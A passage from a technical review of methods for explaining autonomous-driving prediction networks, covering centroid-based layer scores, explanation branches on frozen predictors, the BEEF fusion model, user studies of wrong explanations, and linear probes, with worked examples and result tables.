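Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe don't name the distance measure that determines which centroid is "closest" in the centroid formula, though they mention that other measures and thresholds are possible. In one place they instead describe a correct sample as one that is "close enough to the centroid". Under that rule a sample could be close enough to two centroids or to none, so the scores would mean something different.

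The rule usually uses straight-line distance, which makes it a simple linear classifier because the boundary between two centroids is flat. It can instead compare only the directions of the vectors and ignore their lengths, which can give a different result. For example, with the invented centroids from before, (0.7, 0.3) for cut-ins and (0.2, 0.5) for open roads, a sample with weak activations of (0.3, 0.1) is 0.45 from the cut-in centroid and 0.41 from the open-road centroid, so straight-line distance classifies it as an open road. But its cosine similarity is nearly 1.00 with the cut-in centroid and 0.65 with the open-road centroid, so comparing directions classifies it as a cut-in. If the strength of the activations reflects how close the other car is, for instance, direction may be the better guide to whether that car is cutting in.

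Semantic accuracy also depends on the scale of each unit's activation, which is partly arbitrary. If an engineer doubles the incoming weights and bias of one convolutional unit in Deo and Trivedi's network and halves the weights on its output, the unit's activation doubles but the network's predictions stay the same. The layer's semantic accuracy can still change.

For example, a sample at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.28 from the cut-in centroid at (0.7, 0.3) and 0.30 from the open-road centroid at (0.2, 0.5). Doubling the second unit's values moves the sample to (0.5, 1.0), the cut-in centroid to (0.7, 0.6) and the open-road centroid to (0.2, 1.0). The sample is now closer to the open-road centroid, which is still 0.30 away, while the cut-in centroid is 0.45 away.

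Scaling could have strongly affected the score of the comfort network's input, because Goldman and colleagues list speed in kilometres per hour alongside features that are either 0 or 1. Suppose a jaywalker sample has a speed of 30, while the average is 20 for jaywalkers and 28 for pedestrians. In each frame, speed adds 100 to the squared distance from the jaywalker centroid and only 4 to the squared distance from the pedestrian centroid. The two event features together add 0 to the first distance and 2 to the second, so the sample is closer to the pedestrian centroid even though its jaywalker feature is 1. If all speeds are first divided by 50, the totals become 0.04 for jaywalker and 2.00 for pedestrian, and the sample is classified correctly. Goldman and colleagues don't mention any rescaling, but the input's score of 0.942 suggests that the features were on comparable scales when they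 reached the network.

Dividing each unit by its standard deviation over the training samples removes this dependence on scale, but it also makes a unit that hardly varies count as much as one that varies strongly. A careful comparison of layers would include scores with and without this step.

### Unequal, overlapping and scattered categories

A large category dominates the accuracy score, although it doesn't shift the other centroids, because each centroid averages only its own category's samples. If a sample from the freeway test set counts as correct when the nearest centroid matches any of its labels, always answering "right lane faster" would be correct for at least 43% of the labelled samples. A uniform guess would be correct for 17% of the samples with a single label. A layer could therefore miss every cut-in and still score well above the uniform guess.

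Overlap between categories brings their centroids closer together. If 80% of the samples in each of the two faster-lane categories have both labels, these shared samples contribute equally to both centroids. The distance between the centroids is then a fifth of the distance between the average "left only" and "right only" samples, so small variations in the other units can determine which centroid is nearest to a sample.

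One way to avoid the overlap is to replace the six-way choice with six yes-or-no tests, each with one centroid for samples with the label and one for samples without it. Cut-ins are still so rare that always answering "no left cut-in" would be right almost every time. Averaging the accuracies for samples with and without the label, as in the worked example, would give this strategy a score of 50%.

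A single centroid also works badly when a category consists of several separate clusters. Suppose a researcher merges left and right cut-ins into one category, and a layer places all left cut-ins at (0.1, 0.5), all right cut-ins at (0.9, 0.5) and all open roads at (0.4, 0.5). If the two kinds of cut-in are equally common, their joint centroid is (0.5, 0.5), where there are no cut-ins. The left cut-ins, half of the merged category, are 0.4 away from this centroid but only 0.3 from the open-road centroid, so they all count as errors even though the layer separates the three groups perfectly.

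A similar problem may have affected the comfort network. In its third pooling layer, the centroids scored 0.386, while a small network trained on the same layer scored 0.863. The layer evidently still held much of the information, but in a form that one average per category could not capture. Either scattered clusters or poor scaling could produce this gap.

A category can instead have several centroids. The K-means algorithm divides samples into a chosen number of groups, each with its own centroid. Goldman and colleagues used it to find three driving styles in their participants' rides. With two groups for the merged cut-in category, it would recover the left and right cut-ins, and the invented layer would score 1.0. Extra centroids also give a category more chances to be the nearest, so a researcher would have to use the same number in every layer and check the scores on test samples not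 used to choose that number.

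## Adding an explanation branch to a frozen predictor

Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe use the category averages only to choose a layer. A small second network, the explanation branch, takes that layer's activations as input and outputs semantic categories. A final component, the "explanation maker", turns those categories into a sentence.

### Building and training the branch

The predictor is already trained, and its weights stay fixed. In Deo and Trivedi's network, the explanation branch takes the trajectory encoding as input. This encoding consists of 112 numbers that combine the surrounding traffic with the vehicle's own motion. The decoder still uses them to compute the manoeuvre probabilities and the path, and the branch uses them to compute one value for each of the six freeway categories.

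To train the branch, a program runs a labelled sample through the predictor, passes the trajectory encoding to the branch, and compares the branch's six values with the sample's six labels. The application suggests cross-entropy as the measure of error. For yes-or-no labels, its usual form is

loss = −Σₖ [ yₖ · log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) · log(1 − pₖ) ]

Here yₖ is 1 if category k applies to the sample and 0 if it doesn't, and pₖ is the branch's value for that category, between 0 and 1. If the sample is a slowdown, a value of 0.9 for "slowdown" adds 0.11 to the loss and a value of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training changes the branch's weights to reduce this loss and keeps the predictor's weights fixed.

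The application doesn't give the size of the branch. The smallest version would connect the 112 activations directly to six outputs and have 678 weights, including one constant per output. A larger branch could combine the activations in more complicated ways, but part of a high score would then reflect what the branch itself had learned to compute rather than what the predictor had learned.

The predictor's weights are fixed and the branch's output doesn't go back into the decoder, so the forecasts are the same with or without the branch. A manufacturer can therefore add explanations without making the predictions worse. Fixed weights also make the score more informative about the original network, because training that changed the shared layers might add information about cut-ins that wasn't needed for prediction.

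### From six values to a sentence

Rounding the six values to 0 (no) or 1 (yes) gives a list such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. In the order of the application's categories, this list means that a car has cut in from the right and the left lane is faster. The explanation maker then fills in the template "Output is X because of Y", with X from the decoder and Y from the branch. The application's examples include "Brake because cut in from the right" and "Normal Driving because road is open".

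The zeros can rule out reasons, as in "brake because cut in from right and not lane slowdown". Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe call such explanations contrastive.

They don't specify how the explanation maker chooses which answers to mention. Given the list above and a prediction of braking, "Brake because left lane is faster" fits the template as well as the sentence about the cut-in. An engineer could add a rule that faster lanes may explain lane changes but not braking. The sentences would then sound more sensible because of the engineer's knowledge of driving, but they would not describe the network more accurately.

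### Results for the freeway categories

Explanation accuracy is the share of test samples for which the branch's answer matches the label. For the freeway, Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe report it for each category, along with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC). The curve shows, for every threshold between yes and no, the share of samples with the label that get a yes and the share of samples without it that do. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random sample with the label gets a higher value than a random sample without it.

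Suppose the branch gives two left cut-ins the values 0.8 and 0.4, and three other scenes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If each cut-in is paired with each other scene, the cut-in has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, three of the five answers are correct, so the accuracy is 0.6. Always answering "no" would have the same accuracy, but its ROC AUC would be only 0.5, because it doesn't rank any scene above another.

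| Semantic category | Explanation accuracy | ROC AUC | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.940 | 0.987 | at least 0.757 |
| Cut-in left | 0.744 | 0.752 | at least 0.985 |
| Cut-in right | 0.721 | 0.791 | at least 0.955 |
| Slowdown | 0.867 | 0.944 | at least 0.975 |
| Left lane faster | 0.787 | 0.866 | depends on test set size |
| Right lane faster | 0.776 | 0.849 | depends on test set size |

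The last column follows from the label counts and the minimum test set size of 818,220 samples. If the set is larger, always answering "no" does even better.

For both cut-in categories and for slowdowns, always giving the same answer is more accurate than using the branch. If the score of 0.744 for left cut-ins is ordinary accuracy over the whole test set, the branch gave at least 209,000 wrong answers. At most 11,984 of these can be missed cut-ins, so the rest are false alarms. Even if the branch caught every left cut-in, at most about one in eighteen of its "cut-in left" answers would be correct.

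The branch probably beats a constant answer for the other three categories. It does so for open road if the test set has no more than about 3.3 million samples, and for the faster lanes if the set has between about 1.05 and 3.65 million. With 1.5 million samples, for example, always answering "yes" would be right about 54% of the time for the left lane and 55% for the right, well below the branch's scores.

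The ROC AUC values are all above 0.5, so the trajectory encoding carries some information about every category. It doesn't carry much about left cut-ins, since a scene with a left cut-in gets a higher value than one without only about three times in four.

### What the reported accuracy could mean

Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe don't say whether they gave rare categories extra weight in training or balanced the test samples, but their ROC AUC and accuracy figures suggest that they did something like this. If the branch's values for samples with and without the label form two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold lies halfway between them, the ROC AUC determines the accuracy. For slowdowns, the ROC AUC of 0.944 then corresponds to an accuracy of 0.869, close to the reported 0.867. The reported accuracies for open road, right cut-ins and both faster-lane categories are also within 0.01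 of the calculated values. Left cut-ins don't fit, with a calculated accuracy of 0.685 and a reported accuracy of 0.744.

At the halfway threshold, the branch is wrong equally often on samples with and without the label. This is a reasonable way to test whether a layer contains a category. On this test, 0.867 is a good result, since always giving the same answer would score 0.5 on balanced samples.

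It would still be a poor setting for explanations in a car. If the branch recognised 86.7% of the 20,463 slowdowns and gave false alarms on 13.3% of the other samples, it would produce about 17,700 correct slowdown explanations and at least 106,000 false ones, so at most one in seven would be correct. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more slowdowns. An engineer choosing a threshold would need the numbers of misses and false alarms at different thresholds, which the application doesn't include.

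The application also doesn't report how often all six answers are correct for the same sample. If the accuracies apply to the whole test set and errors in different categories were independent, all six would be correct for only 27% of samples. The errors probably aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but a contrastive sentence is correct only if several answers are correct, so it will be wrong more often than any one of them.

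It is also unclear how much the scores would vary with different traffic. At 40 samples per cut-in, the 11,984 left cut-in samples come from only about 300 separate events. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe report one set of results and don't compare their branch with one attached to the raw tracks or to an untrained copy of the network, so the results can't show how much the predictor's training contributed to making the categories readable.

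### Results for the comfort network

For the driving-comfort network, Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe trained a branch on every layer. Each sample here belongs to one of eight categories, and an answer is correct only if the branch picks that category. The error counts in the table follow from the 18,059 test samples and the rounded accuracies.

| Layer, from input to output | Explanation accuracy | Approximate errors |
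|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.0 | 0 |
| First pooling layer | 0.999 | 18 |
| Second pooling layer | 0.984 | 290 |
| Third pooling layer | 0.863 | 2,470 |
| First dense layer | 0.395 | 10,930 |
| Second dense layer | 0.243 | 13,670 |
| Third dense layer | 0.237 | 13,780 |

The best layer after the input is the first pooling layer, whereas the centroid measure picked the second. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe call their choice a good approximation to the real optimum. An accuracy of 0.984 is close to 0.999, but it means about sixteen times as many errors. As with the centroid scores, the event features in the input may account for much of the high accuracy. The last two layers may again do no better than always naming the largest category, if that category makes up about 24% of the samples.

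Explanation accuracy falls at every step from input to output. This is generally expected, because each layer computes its activations from the previous one and so cannot contain information about the scene that the input lacks. A sufficiently flexible branch with enough training data should therefore do at least as well on the input as on any later layer. Choosing the layer with the highest explanation accuracy thus tends to select the input, where the network has not yet done any of the computation that the explanation is supposed to describe.

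Explanation accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where to attach the branch. The information that remains in a layer near the output could be more relevant to the prediction than the complete description in an earlier layer.

### What "because" adds to the labels

The branch learns labels of the scene, which are assigned by rules that never use the predictor's output. The application nonetheless describes the branch as capturing the category closest to the predicted class. Training supports a statement such as "The network predicts braking, and a car has cut in from the right", but the template joins the two clauses with "because", which implies a causal link that the training doesn't establish.

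Suppose an engineer replaces the decoder with one that predicts normal driving in the current lane for every input. The trajectory encoding hasn't changed, so the branch gives the same answers with the same explanation accuracy. The explanation maker would now produce "Normal driving because cut in from the right", even though cut-ins no longer affect the output.

The application's examples for the comfort network include both "user is uncomfortable because of dense road" and "user is comfortable because of dense road". Both can count as correct, since explanation accuracy measures only whether the category matches its label. Some other feature must have made the network classify the two samples differently, but neither explanation includes it. In another example, the network predicts discomfort "because of jaywalker" in a scene where the car was also going relatively fast. The speed may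 have mattered more than the jaywalker, but the branch has no category for speed.

The "and not because" part has a somewhat better basis. If no car has cut in, a cut-in can't be the reason a driver brakes, and it is unlikely to be the reason for the network's prediction unless the network has mistaken something else for a cut-in. But the template can't rule out a condition that is present but has no effect on the prediction. If a car cuts in while the lane is also slowing down, both answers are yes, and the sentence lists both as reasons even if the network responded to only one.

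The patent's claims also mention "counterfactual explanations". Such an explanation of braking would have to show what the network would have predicted if no car had cut in, but the application doesn't describe how to calculate this.

Human annotations like those Kim describes connect the reason more closely to the action, because the annotator selects a reason for that action from everything visible in the scene. A branch trained on them could learn which circumstances people consider relevant. But the annotators watched human drivers, so their labels explain why a person slowed down. A predictor may have forecast the same slowdown for a different reason.

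In a test, a Motional robotaxi kept stopping near a cyclist, and the safety driver wrongly assumed that the cyclist was the reason (MIT News, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*). Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, explains that the experimental planner, the network that chose the car's path, wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist, and that a backup safety system did the braking. An explanation branch trained on scene labels could have produced "Stopped because of cyclist", and its explanation accuracy would have gone up even though that explanation was wrong. The researchers discovered the problem by using a different design, in which the planner's final stage has to use the named concepts.

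### The case for the method and the evidence from users

Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe argue that the lack of explanations contributes to drivers' discomfort with automated functions. They expect explanations to improve customers' experience and give engineers insight into the system. The method works on an existing network, doesn't change its predictions, and lets the designer choose categories that weren't in the original training data. *Why are you predicting this class?* describes the results for comfort and trajectories as successful.

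They also suggest that a planner could use the categories to choose better actions. This could work even if the categories don't explain the predictions. If the branch indicates that a car is probably cutting in, the planner can leave more room whether or not the predictor took the cut-in into account. However, an autonomous vehicle that already has the lane and speed data can apply most of the labelling rules directly and avoid the branch's errors. The branch is more useful for categories that the rules can't yet determine, such as a cut-in that hasn't happened. Otherwise, the main reason to prefer the branch over the rules is that it might reveal something about the predictor, which is the claim with the weakest evidence.

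The application doesn't report testing the explanations with users. More than 100 people supplied the comfort network's data, but they didn't judge any explanations. *Trusting Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports two large online studies with simulated driving, in which explanations that took into account the risk of the situation and the vehicle's planned actions could reduce discomfort and improve understanding. The paper also presents a way to select the most suitable explanation for a situation and group of users, based partly on measures of trust. An explanation can be suitable in this sense without matching the network's computation.

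In *Why Not Explain?*, Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues compared several types of explanation with 101 participants and found benefits from explanations that name a cause. If people respond to the causal form, that is a reason to use the template, but it also makes an unsupported "because" matter more.

Wrong explanations can do harm even when the car drives well. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of simulated drives. Each participant saw nine situations three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. One explanation was correct, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third got both wrong. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

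| Rating | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The middle column most closely resembles an error by the explanation branch, because the template takes the action from the predictor's output and only the reason from the branch. A wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by about 1.5 points, although the driving was the same. Passengers could easily notice a false "cut-in left" too, since they can see that nobody has cut in.

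The participants were mostly young (average age 23.6) and watched short videos instead of riding in a car. Seeing the same drive with correct and incorrect explanations may have made the errors more noticeable. All three versions included an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether occasional errors are worse than no explanation.

Kaufman and colleagues defined errors by comparing the explanation with the visible scene, which is also how explanation accuracy is measured. A passenger in the robotaxi would probably have accepted "Stopped because of cyclist", since the cyclist was there and the car stopped. High user ratings therefore can't show that an explanation identifies what caused the network's output.

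## Explaining a predicted trajectory from several layers at once

An explanation branch on a frozen network takes input from one layer and does not receive the predicted path that its sentence is meant to explain. *Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion* (Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues, 2020; journal version in *Pattern Recognition*, 2022) describes BEEF (BEhavior Explanation with Fusion), a network that uses both the path and a middle layer. BEEF also differs from Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe's method in that it learns from reasons that people assigned while watching recorded drives, and it trains the predictor and the explanation part together.

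### A predictor that works from video

The predictor estimates the path of the car carrying the camera. Its input is the current front-camera image and the previous 20, taken at three per second over a little under seven seconds. Each image is 90 × 160 pixels, without labels marking the lanes, traffic lights or other vehicles.

A convolutional network with five blocks of layers processes the images. Each block applies some filters within single images and others across successive images, so the network can respond to movement as well as shapes. It starts with weights pretrained on Kinetics, a video dataset for recognising actions.

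The network's final output is joined to a vector for the car's turn signal (left, right or straight on), which indicates where the driver means to go. A GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, then outputs positions one at a time. The part of the training objective that concerns driving is the mean squared error between these positions and the ones the human driver reached.

The GRU outputs 13 positions, from two seconds before the present to two seconds after it. Ben-Younes and colleagues found that learning the past positions as well improved the driving predictions. The explanation module receives all 13 positions as its "predicted trajectory", so about half of its 26 coordinates describe how the car has just been moving rather than what it will do next.

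### The argument for using both the path and the scene

A car may brake for a red light, a pedestrian or a stop sign, and the predicted path can be the same each time, so the path alone can't show the cause. The last layers may not show it either, since they need to keep only the information that determines the path. A middle layer is more likely to retain information about the light or the pedestrian, but it may not yet show how the car will respond.

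Suppose a red light is visible but applies only to the turning lane, and the car drives straight on. The middle layer may represent the red light, and the path shows that the car isn't stopping for it. Only the two together rule out the explanation "stop for red light".

The path helps less when there are two possible causes. If a car stops in front of both a red light and a pedestrian, the path fits either explanation, so the module has to select one using the scene alone.

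### Combining the two by multiplication

For a chosen block L, the module averages each activation map over the whole image and over time. This gives a vector v with one number per map. The predicted coordinates form a second vector, m. In the general bilinear form, the score for cause i is

cᵢ = mᵀ Tᵢ v = Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢ[j, k] · mⱼ · vₖ

The module multiplies every coordinate by every scene feature and gives each product a separate trained weight for each cause. It adds up the weighted products to get a score for each cause, then converts the scores into probabilities.

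An invented example shows how multiplying the inputs differs from adding them. Let m be 1 if the car stops and 0 if it drives on, and let v be the strength of a "red light" activation. In one scene the car stops at a distant light (m = 1, v = 1), and in another it drives past a bright light meant for a different lane (m = 0, v = 2). Adding the inputs, each with a weight of 3, gives both scenes a score of 6. Multiplying them together, with a single weight of 3, gives the first scene a score of 3 and the second a score of 0.

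BEEF uses a restricted version of this formula that *BLOCK* (2019) introduced for answering questions about images and identifying relationships between objects in them. The module converts m and v to lists of 256 numbers, splits each list into five groups, and multiplies only numbers in matching groups. This leaves about 13,000 products instead of 65,536. Ben-Younes and colleagues compare the path to a question, and its cause to an answer that the module finds in the predictor's activations.

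### The cause labels and how to score them

The labels come from the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, which Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Toward Driving Scene Understanding*. It contains 104 hours of driving in the San Francisco Bay Area. Two annotators labelled each drive independently, a third merged their work, and an in-house expert reviewed the result. On ten drives, the third annotator and the expert agreed on 98% of the behaviour labels. Ramanishka and colleagues describe the choice of where each event starts and ends as partly subjective, and they did not measure how consistently annotators made it.

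A cause label gives the immediate reason for a stop or a swerve. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020), which uses the same data, lists five causes for stopping (congestion, a sign, a red light, a crossing vehicle and a pedestrian) and one for steering around something (a parked vehicle).

The score for each cause is its average precision, which is computed by ranking all test frames by the module's confidence in that cause. For each frame that has the label, precision is the share of frames at or above its rank that have the label, and average precision is the mean of these shares. If two frames have the label and the module ranks them first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. Random ranking gives roughly the share of all test frames that have the label. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over the causes, shown in the tables below multiplied by 100.

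| Cause | Random ranking | Branch on the last layer | BEEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 2.73 | 81.25 | 80.38 |
| Sign | 2.49 | 66.59 | 63.41 |
| Red light | 1.22 | 75.46 | 81.94 |
| Crossing vehicle | not given | 31.21 | 41.19 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 0.20 | 25.62 | 27.19 |
| Parked vehicle | 0.15 | 10.24 | 12.18 |
| Mean | | 48.39 | 50.96 |

The random values come from Ramanishka and colleagues, whose first release had no separate label for crossing vehicles. The other columns come from Ben-Younes and colleagues. Almost all of BEEF's advantage over the last-layer branch is in red lights and crossing vehicles. BEEF does slightly worse on signs and congestion.

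Detection of pedestrians and parked vehicles as causes is far better than random ranking but still too unreliable to explain individual stops. Both causes are also very rare. Steering around parked vehicles makes up 0.15% of Ramanishka and colleagues' test set, or little more than two minutes of its roughly 274,000 frames at three per second. They suspected that short events and unusual motion also made these causes hard to detect in their own, weaker system. Ben-Younes and colleagues show one example in which BEEF mislabels a person on a skateboard as a "crossing vehicle".

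### How much the predicted path adds

Ben-Younes and colleagues trained several alternatives. The driving error is the mean squared error of the predicted positions, whose coordinates are in metres.

| What the explanation part receives | mAP | Driving error |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation part | | 1.33 |
| Last layer | 48.39 | 1.36 |
| Last layer and turn signal | 49.98 | not given |
| Third block | 45.39 | 1.38 |
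| Third block and path, joined in one list | 46.64 | 1.38 |
| Third block and path, unrestricted bilinear formula | 49.82 | 1.42 |
| Third block and path, BLOCK (BEEF) | 50.96 | 1.33 |

The score appears to depend heavily on how the module combines its inputs. Adding the path to the third block raises the score by 5.57 points with BLOCK, but by only 1.25 points when the two are joined into one list. Two other multiplicative methods score about 39, lower than without the path.

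The comparison with the last layer is less favourable to BEEF. The turn signal helps determine the path, so BEEF indirectly receives some information about the signal. Giving the turn signal to the last-layer branch as well reduces BEEF's lead from 2.57 points to 0.98. Ben-Younes and colleagues don't report how much scores on the Honda data vary between training runs, so the smaller lead could be due to chance.

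The labels may also favour a module that receives the path. Every cause label implies that the driver stopped or swerved, and in the first release about 93% of the test frames had no cause label. Much of the task is therefore deciding whether the car is responding to anything. The path is direct evidence of that, even if it doesn't help to tell a red light from a sign.

BEEF has the same driving error as the predictor trained without explanations. With the unrestricted formula, the error rises to 1.42, which Ben-Younes and colleagues call a heavy degradation. If these values are in square metres, the typical error grows by about 4 centimetres, from 1.15 to 1.19 metres. Anyone who trains the two parts jointly has to check for this loss of accuracy, which a frozen network avoids.

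### What the layer curve measures

Ben-Younes and colleagues also attached BEEF to each of the five blocks in turn. It scored below the last-layer branch with the early blocks, did best with the third, and then declined, but it still outscored that branch with the fifth. They explain that early activations are too simple to identify causes, while late ones repeat much of the information already in the path.

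The peak at the third block shows that this block best complements the path. Without the path, the last layer scores higher than the third block (48.39 against 45.39), which suggests that causes are more readable in the last layer. The comparison is rough because the two branches may not have been equally large, but it fits the explanation that Ben-Younes and colleagues give. The last layer already carries information about the path, so adding the path helps it little and helps the third block more.

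In the comfort network, by contrast, explanation accuracy fell from input to output. Its inputs included the events that the categories describe, whereas BEEF's predictor starts from pixels and may need several layers of computation before a small module can recognise a traffic light.

Averaging over the image probably lowers the early scores too. Early filters usually respond to simple edges and colours, which occur all over a street scene, so one small light has little effect on the average. Such averaging lowered performance when Ramanishka and colleagues detected manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes from the same recordings. Their network reached an mAP of 13.46 with features averaged over each image, and 26.96 when a small convolution preserved more of the layout. An early block in BEEF could therefore contain information about a cause that the module can't recover from the averages.

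### Why joint training complicates the result

The training objective adds the driving error to a penalty for assigning a low probability to the labelled cause, and both terms change the predictor's weights. When the module uses the third block, the cause labels directly affect blocks one to three. They also affect the later blocks and the GRU, because the module takes the predicted path as input and training can adjust that path to improve the explanations. Ben-Younes and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted formula forces the trajectory prediction to adapt to the explanation task in this way.

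A network trained only to drive might represent red lights and stop signs almost identically in its third block, since both require a stop. Joint training with semantic labels would push the block to separate them, and the module could then distinguish them with high accuracy. That accuracy would reflect a real difference in the block's representations, but the difference would come from the labels, and the part of the network that drives might still not use it.

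Because of joint training, the five points on the layer curve also come from five separately trained networks. A low score for the first block may therefore reflect how hard the labels are to learn from that block, rather than a lack of information in the first block of an ordinary driving network.

A cleaner test would train the predictor on driving alone, freeze it, and train one module per block. Ben-Younes and colleagues had such a predictor (first row of the table above) but report no explanation scores for it. The test would also need a copy of the predictor trained only on Kinetics, because a network that has learned to recognise actions in video might distinguish a pedestrian from a car before it has seen any driving data.

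### Human reasons as a substitute for the network's reasons

Ben-Younes and colleagues acknowledge that they have no labels for why their network chose a path. They assume instead that a network learning to imitate a human driver makes its decisions for the same reasons as the driver. Kim, whose dataset they also use, likewise says that nobody can currently obtain human explanations of what the controller was computing.

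There is a reasonable case for the assumption. A network that stops at red lights and goes at green ones, in many places and all kinds of traffic, has to use the light or something that changes with it. Imitation therefore rules out many reasons unrelated to human drivers' reasons.

The module can give the wrong reason for a prediction when several things in the scene change together. When the light turns red at a busy junction, the cars ahead stop and the cross traffic starts to move. A network could correctly predict a stop from the other cars alone, while the label for that scene is "red light". Training would then teach the module to answer "red light", and its score would improve even though the network hadn't used the light.

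Like explanation accuracy, mAP measures only agreement with the labels, so it can't show whether BEEF is explaining the predictor's decisions. Ben-Younes and colleagues compare BEEF with a system that recognises causes directly from the video and contains no driving model. That system scores 49.9, about one point below BEEF, although it can also use future frames. It can't be explaining a predictor's decisions, so BEEF's similar score doesn't show that BEEF is doing so.

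### Full sentences instead of cause labels

Ben-Younes and colleagues also trained a version that writes sentences, using the dashboard videos and human explanations that Kim describes. In this version, the predictor outputs acceleration and change of course instead of positions, and the module combines the second and last blocks. The main metric, CIDEr-D, measures how closely the wording matches the human explanation. BEEF scored 97.3, compared with 92.1 for the last block alone, 83.5 for the second block alone and 69.5 for Kim's best model. A baseline that always writes "because the light is red" scored 59.5.

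In this version, the code that Ben-Younes and colleagues published trains the driving network first, then the sentence generator. That is closer to the cleaner test, but neither the code's instructions nor the paper specifies whether the driving network's weights stay fixed while the sentence generator is trained.

The BEEF paper reports a manual check of 34 generated sentences, 29 of which were judged correct. Six of the human explanations for these scenes mention pedestrians or other people, but none of BEEF's sentences does. Where annotators wrote that the car was waiting for pedestrians to cross, BEEF generated "because there is a stop sign". There may have been a stop sign, in which case the sentence describes the scene correctly but does not give the annotator's reason.

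### Later work on driving explanations

Zablocki's (2025) slides, *Explaining vision-based driving models*, list BEEF among driving models that explain themselves, note "potential faithfulness issues" and rate this type of model as not faithful. Zablocki calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's processing. The rating covers the whole group, and the slides contain no new measurement of BEEF.

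Zablocki rates counterfactual images as faithful. These are camera images edited with small, meaningful changes that alter the model's decision. In one study, a classifier predicted whether a car could turn right, and obstacles on both sides of the road wrongly influenced its output. None of the 20 participants without explanations discovered this flaw, but 13 of the 20 who saw counterfactual images did. The model was not a trajectory predictor, but a similar flaw could go unnoticed in BEEF, whose module can output only one of six causes.

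The labels have become more detailed. *CASCADE* (2026) covers 2,066 driving clips of 20 seconds each and labels the chains of vehicles, people and objects that affect the recorded car. Experts spent between half an hour and two hours on each clip, or at least 1,000 hours in total for about 11.5 hours of driving. Such labels can show that a car stopped because the one ahead was waiting for a pedestrian, which Honda's six categories can't express. They still describe causes in the recorded traffic, so using them to explain a predictor requires the same assumption about imitation.

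More recent driving systems often write out their reasoning before they output a path. These are large vision-language models, so their results serve only as a comparison for convolutional predictors. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, whereas removing information about the car's own state and route lowered them sharply. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that inserting contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and aggressive acceleration, produced nearly identical paths as long as the model had the camera images or the car's past motion. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path much less than blanking the camera images did.

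In those models the text comes before the path and could in principle affect it. BEEF computes the path first and passes nothing from the explanation back to the GRU, so replacing "red light" with "pedestrian" in a trained BEEF's explanation cannot change the predicted path. To test whether the explanation names what shaped the path, one has to change what the path is computed from, for example by removing the pedestrian from the video, and run the predictor again.

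## Linear probes and other measures of what a layer encodes

Before asking whether a category affects a forecast, a researcher needs to know whether the layer contains it. A linear probe can test this with less risk than a large explanation branch of computing the category itself. It is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on one layer's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. For an activation vector a, the probe computes

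p = softmax(W a + b)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only W and b, usually to minimise cross-entropy. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* notes that this training problem is convex, so the probe can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. The smallest explanation branch for Deo and Trivedi's network, which connects 112 activations directly to six outputs, would be a linear probe with six yes-or-no answers in place of the softmax.

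Convolutional layers can be too large to probe directly. The early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, output a few million numbers, so one probe on such a layer would take up gigabytes. The same paper suggests using a fixed random subset of the activations or pooling each activation map. Pooling discards position, as BEEF's averaging did. In Deo and Trivedi's first convolution, the averages would no longer directly show how far ahead a car is, and "open road" depends on that distance.

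### Why the best probe can't do worse than centroids

Semantic accuracy, the nearest-centroid score, is closely related to probe accuracy. Call the centroids of two categories μ₁ and μ₂. A sample a is closer to μ₁ if

‖a − μ₁‖² < ‖a − μ₂‖²

Expanding both sides produces the term ‖a‖² on each, which cancels. What remains is

2(μ₁ − μ₂) · a > ‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₂‖²

The left side is a weighted sum of the activations and the right side is a constant, so this is a linear classifier whose weights are fixed by the centroids. A linear probe can use these weights or any others, so the best linear classifier makes at most as many errors on the same data as this one. With more than two categories, each category c gets the linear score 2μ_c · a − ‖μ_c‖², and the classifier picks the category with the highest score (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in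 Self-Supervised Learning*).

For the invented centroids used earlier, (0.7, 0.3) for cut-ins and (0.2, 0.5) for open roads, the rule classifies a sample as a cut-in if a₁ − 0.4a₂ is above 0.29. The table compares it with another linear rule on the same four samples as before.

| Label | Activations (invented) | a₁ − 0.4a₂ (cut-in above 0.29) | 3a₁ + 2a₂ (cut-in above 2.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.52, correct | 2.2, correct |
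| Cut-in | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.20, wrong | 2.2, correct |
| Open road | (0.1, 0.6) | −0.14, correct | 1.5, correct |
| Open road | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.38, wrong | 2.1, correct |

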